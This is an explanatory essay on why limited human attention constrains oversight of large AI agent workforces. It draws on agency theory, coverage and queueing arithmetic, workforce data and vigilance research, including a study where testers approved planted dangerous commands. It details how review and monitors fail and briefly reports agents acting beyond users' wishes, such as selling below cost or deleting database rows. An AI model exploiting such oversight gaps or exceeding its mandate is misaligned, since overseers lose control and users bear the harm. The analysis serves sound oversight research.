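# Human attention as the limit on overseeing large AI workforces

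## Cheap records and scarce attention

When an organisation gives work to AI agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools), the people responsible for that work have limited attention for overseeing it. Attention here means the time and concentration to read, judge and decide. Software can store every step an agent takes at little cost, including each command, message and payment, and often the reasoning text that the model generated beforehand. But the manager responsible still reads at about the same speed as people always have. An agent that runs overnight can leave behind more text than its manager could read in a week.

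Economists and lawyers have studied a closely related problem for decades, mostly in human agents. Their terms apply well here, though they were concerned with a different shortage.

### Principals, agents and agency cost

The standard definitions come from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. An agency relationship, in their sense, is a contract under which one or more persons (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform some service for them, and hand over some authority to make decisions. Shareholders stand in this relation to a chief executive. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish. The principal can narrow the gap by offering suitable incentives and by paying for monitoring. The agent can also spend resources, on what the two economists call bonding: guarantees that it will not take certain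 harmful actions, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Some gap nearly always remains, and its money value to the principal is the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum:

agency cost = monitoring expenditure + bonding expenditure + residual loss

The terms depend on one another. A principal who stops paying for monitoring still bears a cost of delegation, because the residual loss grows. Jensen and Meckling measure this loss after both sides have chosen their best levels of monitoring and bonding, and they expect it to be positive in most relationships, so even a well-run firm will usually have some.

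An AI system fits the definition imperfectly, because it signs no contract and may do damage without acting out of self-interest. The sum still applies, since a wrongly issued refund costs a shop the same whether greed or a misread invoice caused it. The closest equivalent to bonding is probably what the system's developer spends on tests and warranties.

In the older theory, monitoring is expensive mainly because of hidden action, meaning conduct the principal cannot observe and must infer from results. When a travelling sales representative has a bad month, for example, the employer sees the figures but cannot tell idleness from bad luck. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article that applies agency theory and the common law of agency to AI, treats hidden action as part of a wider information asymmetry. The agent knows more than the principal about its own abilities before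 it gets the job, and about its conduct once it has the job.

The epigraph Jensen and Meckling chose is a passage in which Adam Smith complains that the directors of joint-stock companies, because they manage other people's money, will not watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" as partners who manage their own. With an AI workforce, the attention that runs short is the principal's, rather than the agent's as in Smith's example.

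### What monitoring consists of

The word "monitoring" covers a good deal. Jensen and Meckling stretched it beyond observation to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules, anything by which a principal controls what an agent does. Even in the narrow sense of keeping watch, it runs together four activities whose costs now move in different directions:

- Recording: a system stores what the agent did.
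- Reading: a person looks at the record.
- Understanding: that person grasps what the action did, and whether the principal would have wanted it.
- Acting in time: someone stops, reverses or corrects the action before the harm is done or has spread.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. But it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money.

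A full sales log of such a shop would contain those sales, but someone would still have to open it, notice that the cubes sold for less than they cost, and change the prices before the month ended. The loss is hard to notice because a discount to one customer is ordinary. The loss shows only across many entries, and only to a reader who knows what the stock cost. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the trouble ran through the whole period of autonomous operation rather than lying in one erroneous output.

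*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) summarises a finer breakdown of attention that Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at Harvard, drew up in 1971. A person who pays attention has to recognise roughly what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it by asking what it resembles, decide on a response, carry it out, and learn from the result. Recording supplies material for these steps but doesn't perform any of them. Deutsch also insisted that attention requires memory. For example, an overseer who has never seen an ordinary week of sales has nothing to compare a strange one with.

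A person can read and understand a record too late to act on it. Kolt uses "monitoring" to mean tracking and exposing bad conduct, and points out that monitoring alone does not prevent or punish it. For example, a manager who reads on Friday about a payment that went out on Monday can no longer stop it. The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and a person noticing it, and a fast agent can take many more actions in that time.

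### From scarce information to scarce attention

Agency theory treated information as the scarce input because, for most of its history, information was expensive to get. A supervisor had to stand on the factory floor, and an auditor had to travel to the branch and go through its books. Kolt gives the usual account, in which an employer struggles to find out whether an employee has done the work well because direct observation costs too much and performance measures can mislead. Kolt also quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1968 comment that a principal picks an agent for specialised knowledge and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

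The standard formal models did the same. They assume that a principal who obtains a signal about the agent's conduct makes full use of it without further effort. This was a fair simplification when signals were few, since an owner who receives one set of accounts each quarter can be expected to study them. Jensen and Meckling did remark in a footnote that Herbert Simon's 1955 model of human choice included the costs of search and computation, and that this had important implications for how managers behave. However, their own sum has no separate term for these costs.

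Simon gave the talk *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) as professor of computer science and psychology at Carnegie-Mellon University. He argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He illustrated this with his neighbours, who had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. The neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits, and a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. The practical problem is then how to allocate a person's attention among the many claims on it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the talk.

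Simon concluded that where information is abundant, most of its cost is the recipient's time. He suggested that his friends work out what a daily newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. He said the total alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. His conclusion applies directly to AI agents, whose raw logs have not been edited, whereas a newspaper's editors have already left out most of the day's events.

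Caulfield quotes his cautionary tale about a Foreign Office. When a lot was happening in the world, the teletype machines that carried incoming dispatches fell behind, so the ministry replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could take in the larger volume. The new printers moved the backlog from the machines to the officials' desks. A firm that responds to worries about its AI agents by keeping fuller logs may be making the same mistake.

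Simon's remedy was to design systems that take in more information than they give out. A computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", as extracts from his talk in Conversable Economist put it. *Information and Attention*, a web page on Simon's principle, quotes the same talk as saying that such a system has to be an "information condenser". A logging system that stores every action and passes all of them to a manager condenses nothing, so by this test it adds to the load, though it may be worth having for other reasons, such as an inquiry after an accident.

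### Agents at speed and scale

Kolt brings the two lines of thought together through agency law, though attention is not the central concept. The argument starts with human agents, whom principals have never monitored completely because full information costs too much or requires skills the principals lack. Even experts cannot assess some conduct. When an investment adviser makes a decision, for example, there may be no standard for judging it at the time. AI agents make these problems worse. A developer can make any number of copies of one trained system, and the copies may work too fast for any supervisor to keep up. Their tasks can include business decisions that are hard to grade. They may also do things nobody predicted, so an overseer has little idea where to look.

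The usual substitutes for monitoring are also less effective with AI agents. An employer can watch an employee less closely when commission, shares or the fear of dismissal make the employee want what the employer wants. Kolt argues that an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so bonuses and penalties have little effect on it. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence in unfamiliar situations rather than from poor motivation. If employers can rely less on incentives, they have to rely more on monitoring, just when people find it hardest to do.

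Kolt concludes from this that human oversight is not an adequate solution on its own. Relying on it too heavily is impractical and defeats the purpose of using agents, since a principal who checks every step saves little labour. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly find the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the tools to supervise agents effectively or to intervene.

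Kolt concedes that AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than human ones. Developers can design them to keep detailed records of their own activity, and can inspect their intermediate reasoning text, which no employer can do with an employee. But that text can grow too long for a user to follow, or give a false picture of how the agent reached its decision. Much of what the older theory called hidden action is now in records that nobody has read.

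This case rests on two separate obstacles, the volume of agents' actions and the difficulty of judging them. Because agents are cheap to copy and work fast, volume would be a problem even if every action were easy to judge. Some actions would be hard to judge even if they came from a single slow agent, and adding reviewers would not help if none of them had the expertise. Difficulty affects the supply of attention mainly because hard cases take longer to review. Kolt argues from theory and legal doctrine, so it remains unclear how large either effect is in practice.

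### The claim and the doubts about it

A simple expression makes the claim precise. Leave aside budgets, pay and operating rules, and consider only the cost of keeping watch on a group of agents over some period:

monitoring cost ≈ rN + whn

Here N is the number of actions the agents take and r is the cost of recording each one. A person examines n of those actions, spending h hours on each, and an hour of that person's time costs w. In the settings that classic agency theory described, r was high because recording an action meant sending someone to observe it. As r falls towards zero, the first term can stay small even while N grows very large. The second term does not shrink in the same way, because h depends on how fast a person can read and judge. The claim to be tested is therefore that once recording is cheap, the cost of monitoring is mainly the cost of attention. Any harm from the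 N − n unexamined actions adds to the residual loss unless another safeguard catches it.

The principal can buy more attention by hiring reviewers, which raises n and increases the cost in direct proportion. The reviewers are also agents, so someone has to check whether they are reading carefully. Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation.

There are three main reasons to doubt the claim, and Simon's talk contains a version of each.

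An AI system can now read another system's log far faster than any person can. It could serve as what Simon called an information condenser, a machine or department that takes in a lot of material and passes on a little. If the AI system's judgment is good enough, n no longer has to be the number of actions a person examines, and h no longer determines the resources oversight requires. Kolt describes AI monitors as "promising—though potentially perilous".

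People don't need to read the records of most actions. A sensible manager would not want to hear that an agent had opened a file or corrected a spelling mistake, and a spending limit can block an oversized payment without anyone reading the record. Simon thought that a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, not bring the manager everything. On this view, a large N − n is a sign of sound delegation, and comparing the number of actions with the number of reviewers is not useful.

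The people who deploy agents can slow the work by making an agent wait for approval before it commits money or deletes data, or by running fewer agents. Simon's father taught him a similar rule, which Conversable Economist includes among the extracts: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The salesman talks faster than the customer can think, but a customer who goes home without signing has until the next day to find the flaw in the argument.

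## How much of an AI workforce's output people can review

Whether a firm can make its agents wait for approval depends on how many approvals its people can give in a day. An invented company, the example firm, runs 1,000 AI agents that each take 50 actions a day, such as issuing a refund, changing a customer's record or paying a supplier, for a total of 50,000. Fifty of these actions are bad, meaning that the principal would have stopped them, and nobody at the firm knows in advance which fifty. The firm has five reviewers, who each have six hours a day for this work and take three minutes per case, so each can review 120 cases a day and all five can review 600.

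The firm's coverage is the share of all actions that a person examines. Here it is 600 out of 50,000, or 1.2%.

### What changes coverage

Keep N, n and h from the expression for monitoring cost, and count over one day. If A agents take s actions each, and q reviewers work t hours each, then

coverage = n / N = (q × t / h) / (A × s)

For the example firm this is (5 × 6 / 0.05) / (1,000 × 50) = 0.012. Changing the numbers of agents and reviewers, or the agents' speed, gives:

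| Change | Actions a day | Reviews a day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 600 | 1.2% |
| Twice as many agents | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% |
| Agents twice as fast | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% |
| Twice as many agents, each twice as fast | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% |
| Twice as many reviewers | 50,000 | 1,200 | 2.4% |
| 417 reviewers | 50,000 | 50,040 | 100% |

A firm can double its agents by starting more copies of the same software, but to double its reviewers it has to hire and train five people. Coverage holds steady only if review hours grow as fast as the number of actions. The figure of 417 reviewers means that, if the agents work the same hours as the reviewers, they take about 417 actions in the three minutes one reviewer spends on a case.

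Even full review might be worthwhile. If a person would need 15 minutes to do each action by hand, the agents save 12,500 hours of labour a day, and checking every action takes 2,500 hours. Kolt's point that a principal who checks every step saves little labour applies most where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

The three minutes per case is the least certain number in the calculation. For a study called *Working with AI*, economists at Anthropic interviewed managers and staff at 58 American client firms. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that one firm expected automation to cut its planned hiring of application processors by 90%, but its staff still spent more than ten minutes checking some applications when two would now have been enough. The example firm's reviewers would examine 900 actions a day at two minutes each, but only 180 at ten minutes, so coverage could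 range from 0.36% to 1.8%. Inc. Russia attributes the slow checking to fear of losing jobs. A conscientious reviewer might also take ten minutes, so a manager can't tell from the time alone why a check was slow.

### Why a queue grows before reviewers run out of time

Coverage doesn't measure how long an action waits for review, which matters when an agent must hold a payment until somebody approves it. Suppose the example firm sends some actions to its reviewers and lets the rest go ahead. Twenty cases may arrive within ten minutes and then none for a while, and some take one minute to judge while others take ten. Cases that come after a burst or a hard case have to wait, even on a day when the reviewers have enough hours in total.

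Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest version of this. It treats the five reviewers as one person working five times as fast, and assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times also vary at random (with an exponential distribution). In the long run,

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (C − λ)

where C is the number of cases the reviewers can handle in a day and λ is the average number that arrive. The answer comes out in working days of six hours, or 360 minutes. With 500 cases a day it is 1/100 of a day, which is 3.6 minutes. With 590 it is 1/10 of a day, or 36 minutes, and with 599 a whole working day. Above 600 the backlog grows without end. At 700 cases a day it grows by about 100 daily, and after 20 working days some 2,000 cases are waiting, more than three days' work.

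If a manager loosened the rule for sending cases to a person so that reviewers received 590 cases a day (1.18% of the firm's actions) instead of 500 (1%), the average wait would be ten times as long. The average number of pending cases, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each case spends in the system, would rise from 5 to 59. If agents stop work while their cases are pending, an average of 59 of the 1,000 agents would then be idle at any moment. To keep waits short, the firm has to accept that reviewers will sometimes have nothing to review. At 500 cases a day, this is about a sixth of their time.

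The simplification makes the times look slightly shorter than they would be. With five separate reviewers, each needing three minutes per case on average, the same assumptions give about 5.2 minutes at 500 cases a day and 37.5 at 590. These are also long-run averages, and a team that started with an empty queue at 590 cases a day would take weeks to approach them. The assumption that cases arrive independently is probably the least realistic one for AI agents. A thousand copies of one system may all encounter the same confusing invoice format on the same morning, and such a burst makes the queue much longer than the formula gives.

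### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who studied how one operator controls several robots reached a similar limit from the operator's side. They call the number of machines a person can run at once the fan-out:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it each time it needs attention. An operator who can leave each robot alone for 27 minutes and needs three minutes to set it going again can run ten robots. If the robots improve and can work alone for 54 minutes, the same operator can run 19. These figures are upper limits because they assume that no two robots need help at once and that the operator loses no time remembering what each was doing.

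Each reviewer at the example firm has 200 agents. Spending three minutes on each takes 600 minutes, so every agent works unattended for almost ten working hours between visits. An agent takes about 83 actions per round and the reviewer examines one of them, which gives the same 1.2%.

Some evidence suggests that people leave agents alone for longer than they used to. Anthropic found that its own staff intervened in sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Success on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Among Claude Code users generally, the median work step lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the longest runs have become longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from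 under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic found that these runs shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

These figures measure how long people leave agents alone, which may be longer than they should. A longer neglect time doesn't by itself raise the fan-out, because a longer run usually leaves more to check. If interaction time doubles whenever neglect time does, the fan-out stays the same. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, and that one of its models could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Someone reviewing such a task properly has to go through 12 hours' worth of another worker's decisions.

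### Evidence from firms that use agents heavily

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), published by the company's research institute, combines staff records and logs of AI use with surveys, calendars, hiring decisions and 17 interviews. Nathan Wilmers of MIT and Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian wrote it with Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who are economists at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

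In March 2026 the agents' working hours overtook the employees' for the first time, counting both agents that run on their own and interactive ones that an employee directs. By August the interactive agents alone were working six hours for every hour worked by the people directing them. The two figures count different sets of agents, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person. For agents they added up running time, including that of subagents (helpers that an agent starts), and left out any wait longer than 30 minutes. An hour of agent time is therefore not equivalent to an hour of human work. But a person responsible for six agent-hours every hour can spend at most ten minutes reviewing each one, even if they do nothing else.

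The interactive agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Even taken with the six-to-one ratio, the idle time is weaker evidence of a severe shortage of attention than it seems. Some of it may come from sessions that people left open over lunch or overnight. An agent that works for 45 seconds and then waits three minutes for someone to read its answer and reply is also idle 80% of the time, even if that person has only one agent and nothing else to do. An idle agent also costs little, so a firm that values its engineers' time far above its agents' would rather leave several agents idle than keep an engineer waiting.

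Diario TI reports that employees in non-technical departments would need more than half of a working week to read everything their agents produced. The researchers also tracked meta-work, which covers writing instructions, coordinating several agents, building systems to keep track of them, and checking their results. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, as Business Today also reports. The increase shows that managing agents takes more effort, but not how much of that effort is oversight, because checking is only one part of meta-work.

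The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, so employees didn't gain time for review from elsewhere in the day. Inc. Russia attributes part of the increase to growth in the workforce, now above 3,500 people, but technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more time in meetings.

The amount of work to check has grown quickly. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, commits (saved sets of changes to code) per engineer rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, and contracts per legal worker rose 3.1-fold. In Anthropic's June report, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. They are still close to the right measure of reviewers' work, since somebody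 has to read them. A team that spent an hour a day per engineer reading code in 2024 would need eight hours to read the new volume at the same pace. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and it now also has Claude read every proposed change.

These findings come from a single, unusual company that builds and sells the agents and has strong reasons to use them heavily. Wilmers and colleagues warn against applying the results to the wider labour market. They also found no difference between human and agent code on several signs of later correction or deletion, though these don't capture every aspect of quality. So the reviewers may be overloaded without the code getting noticeably worse.

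Evidence from other firms is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In the 66 interviews for *Working with AI*, the most frequently mentioned problem was the volume of output people had to check, with 49 mentions compared with four for regulation. Of about 300 uses of AI, 55% increased the amount or quality of work, while in 5% checking cancelled out the time saved. All the firms were Anthropic customers, and the evidence is mainly self-reported.

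The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports a larger estimate of the burden, from a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Much of that is repair work rather than oversight, the hours are self-reported, and an AI company, Glean, sponsors the institute behind the survey. The more telling result may be that 41% admitted to sometimes handing over AI-generated work that they had the authority to pass on but couldn't explain.

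### When a person approves everything and understands little

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyses that situation in software teams where agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each change before it goes live. G is the rate at which decisions needing approval arise, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their formal right to make it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision does and how it might fail well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and no one had both authority and capacity.

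When G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand the changes they approve. As G rises past H, they have less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds τH, a reviewer has less than the minimum time needed to understand a change, and approval becomes a ritual. The threshold τ varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's skill and the tools available. If the example firm required a signature on all 50,000 actions, G would be 83 times H and reviewers would have about two seconds for each action. At the end of the day, the firm would have 50,000 recorded approvals, and the records wouldn't show which few someone had read.

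They add that more automated testing makes the problem worse. A reviewer short of time checks that the tests passed instead of reading the code, and over time loses the habit of reading code at all. They accept that the tests catch errors, but worry that nobody who signs off on the code understands it.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and say they need none, because their result follows from their assumptions. That is fair for the central point, since five people cannot understand 50,000 actions in a day. The sudden change at τ is less certain, because it depends on reviewers spreading their time evenly and giving every case too little. If they instead read 600 actions properly and approved the rest unread, they would still understand those 600, and the share of decisions that somebody understood would fall gradually as G rose. Experiments would have to show which of these overworked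 reviewers actually do. The argument also covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. If just 500 of the example firm's actions were of that kind, G would be below H and the reviewers could keep up.

### Limiting agents to what people can review

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options for a firm: it can run fewer agents in parallel, make someone answerable for whole batches of decisions or for the system's results, or let the automated system decide and accept the consequences as the organisation's own liability. Only the first keeps a person responsible for each decision, but it gives up the advantage of scale. With five reviewers, the example firm could run 12 of its 1,000 agents if a person had to examine every action, or 10 if it also wanted short waits.

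Few firms would buy 1,000 agents and switch off 988 of them. A less drastic option is to limit only the actions that could do serious damage. The firm might let agents draft letters and sort files freely but make them wait for review before paying a new supplier, and cap these payments at about 500 a day. At that level the queue stays short, with an average of five agents waiting at any time. This approach depends on the firm identifying the dangerous actions in advance, which is harder when agents do things nobody predicted.

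Slowing agents down may also reduce a firm's output by less than the count of lost actions suggests. Anthropic's June report cites Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, found a similar pattern among more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to Diario TI's summary of the September 2026 version, successive generations of AI tools raised commits by 240% but released versions by only 30%. The study compared matched groups of developers and was not a randomised experiment, and review is only one of several steps between writing code and releasing it. But a firm whose extra code is already piling up awaiting review loses little by producing it more slowly.

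The sacrifice puts a firm at a disadvantage when a competitor removes the review step. If a rival of the example firm ran all 1,000 agents without review, it would have the whole fleet's output and no reviewers to pay. Its errors might take months to surface, and some of the losses might fall on customers or the public. Customers can easily compare the two firms' prices but not the share of actions a person examined, so the careful firm has trouble charging more to cover its reviews. Lawsuits, insurers and lost contracts can push firms to keep review, most strongly where the harm is large and easy to trace to the firm that caused it.

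Anthropic describes a similar bind in the development of AI itself. The company thinks more time to deal with the technology would probably be good, but that one developer stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. A shared limit on unreviewed actions would also be difficult to verify, since each firm would need a way to check that its rivals' reviewers were actually reading what they approved.

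## How reviewers' judgment changes under heavy load

The example firm's coverage of 1.2% includes every action a person examines, whether or not that person would notice a fault in it. People often miss faults that are in front of them, and psychologists have measured when this happens among radiologists, baggage screeners and pilots. The findings are relevant because a reviewer of AI agents also spends long sessions looking for rare faults in the work of a machine that is usually right.

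### Why people miss faults they have looked at

Attention fades during a long watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who monitor automated systems, cites experiments going back to Mackworth in which people became worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. The signals in such experiments are brief, but a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A stored agent log also remains available, so a reviewer whose mind drifts can reread it. Someone whose mind drifts while watching an agent work live may miss the moment to stop it.

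People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, they also decided much faster that nothing was there.

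Radiologists in a working clinic also missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, so that about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Rarity was not the only difference, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

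Bad actions at the example firm are rarer still, at one in 1,000. The closest figures come from a baggage-screening game, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so the result applies best to an unusual kind of fault among more familiar ones.

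Researchers have proposed two explanations for the rarity effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from its surroundings) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). In most earlier studies, rarity mainly changed the criterion. People who seldom find anything want stronger evidence, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

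It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to people who review agents. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it disappeared when participants did not learn whether each answer was right, and agent reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was a mistake. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect on misses, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if they had the chance. A firm could give its reviewers that chance by holding each approved payment for a few minutes.

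Having other work to do can also make reviewers check less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, and finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An engineer who writes code while three agents run in other windows is in this position. A reviewer with no other duties should be less prone to complacency.

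Skill fades more slowly, over months. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. A reviewer who no longer writes contracts may eventually struggle to see what is wrong with one, even when rested and undistracted.

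### A dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct evidence about people approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier, an AI system that allows or blocks actions, makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

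A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

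| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. A second check by equally inattentive people would therefore have added very little to the classifier's result.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with the laboratory research, but its cause is unclear. The testers may have been tired, or they may have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Load explains only part of the failure, since testers let through about 83% of the dangerous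 commands even early in a session.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where destroying a database would have had no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own code, or less careful under a deadline. The commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones would probably have fooled more people. The post also gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, and a tester who blocked every command would have scored 100%.

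Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a more cautious assessment. At that time, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted, and Anthropic conceded that someone who reviews every action carefully might be less safe switching to auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence of how well careful reviewers do.

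Users approve 97% of permission prompts, a rate that careful reviewers could also produce. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, as at the example firm, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The rate is therefore weak evidence of reflexive clicking, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of that. Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to check each step. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have set rules that allow any shell command, or nearly any, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

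Anthropic also compared harm in manually approved and auto-mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

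This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups. The sample contains only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so the percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use. If the safety systems tended to flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes, that alone could produce a gap. The result is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

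### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully. A plan usually comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the goal, and it describes the work in ordinary language. A command may be one of dozens that interrupt the user in the middle of something else, and its effect can depend on a file or setting that isn't on the screen. Rejecting a bad plan can also save hours of work.

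The difference in rejection rates doesn't prove this. A plan contains more choices to disagree with than a command does, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Users who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or more definite opinions. To compare attention directly, Anthropic would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands and count how many people found each.

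Even a careful reading of an agent's plan can miss problems, because the agent may do something else. For example, a plan to tidy up old files may look sensible to a user who would object to a command that deletes a shared folder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

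Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### What 600 reviews are worth

The number of faults that reviewers find in a day is

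faults found = n × p × c

where n is the number of actions they examine, p is the share of those that are bad, and c is the catch rate, the share of bad actions in front of them that they recognise. If the example firm's reviewers choose their 600 actions at random, 0.6 of these are bad on average, and perfect reviewers would find three in a five-day week.

If reviewers catch only one in seven of the bad actions they review, close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, they find one about every 12 working days, while the agents take more than 580. Each discovery takes 350 hours of review instead of 50, and the 600 reviews find only as many bad actions as 86 perfect reviews would. If a sorting rule put all 50 bad actions among the 600, the reviewers would still approve about 43 of them, unless seeing bad actions more often made them more alert.

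A catch rate of one in seven may be too pessimistic for people who spend three minutes on each case and have no other work. But the firm can't assume that c stays the same when it changes n. If reviewers took six minutes per case, they would examine 300 actions and find more faults overall only if the catch rate more than doubled, to above 29%. Adding cases could also lower c. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of bad actions in the first 50 cases of the day and 5% in the remaining 70. The average is then 10%, and the reviewer makes only 29% of the day's catches in the last three and a half hours of a six-hour day.

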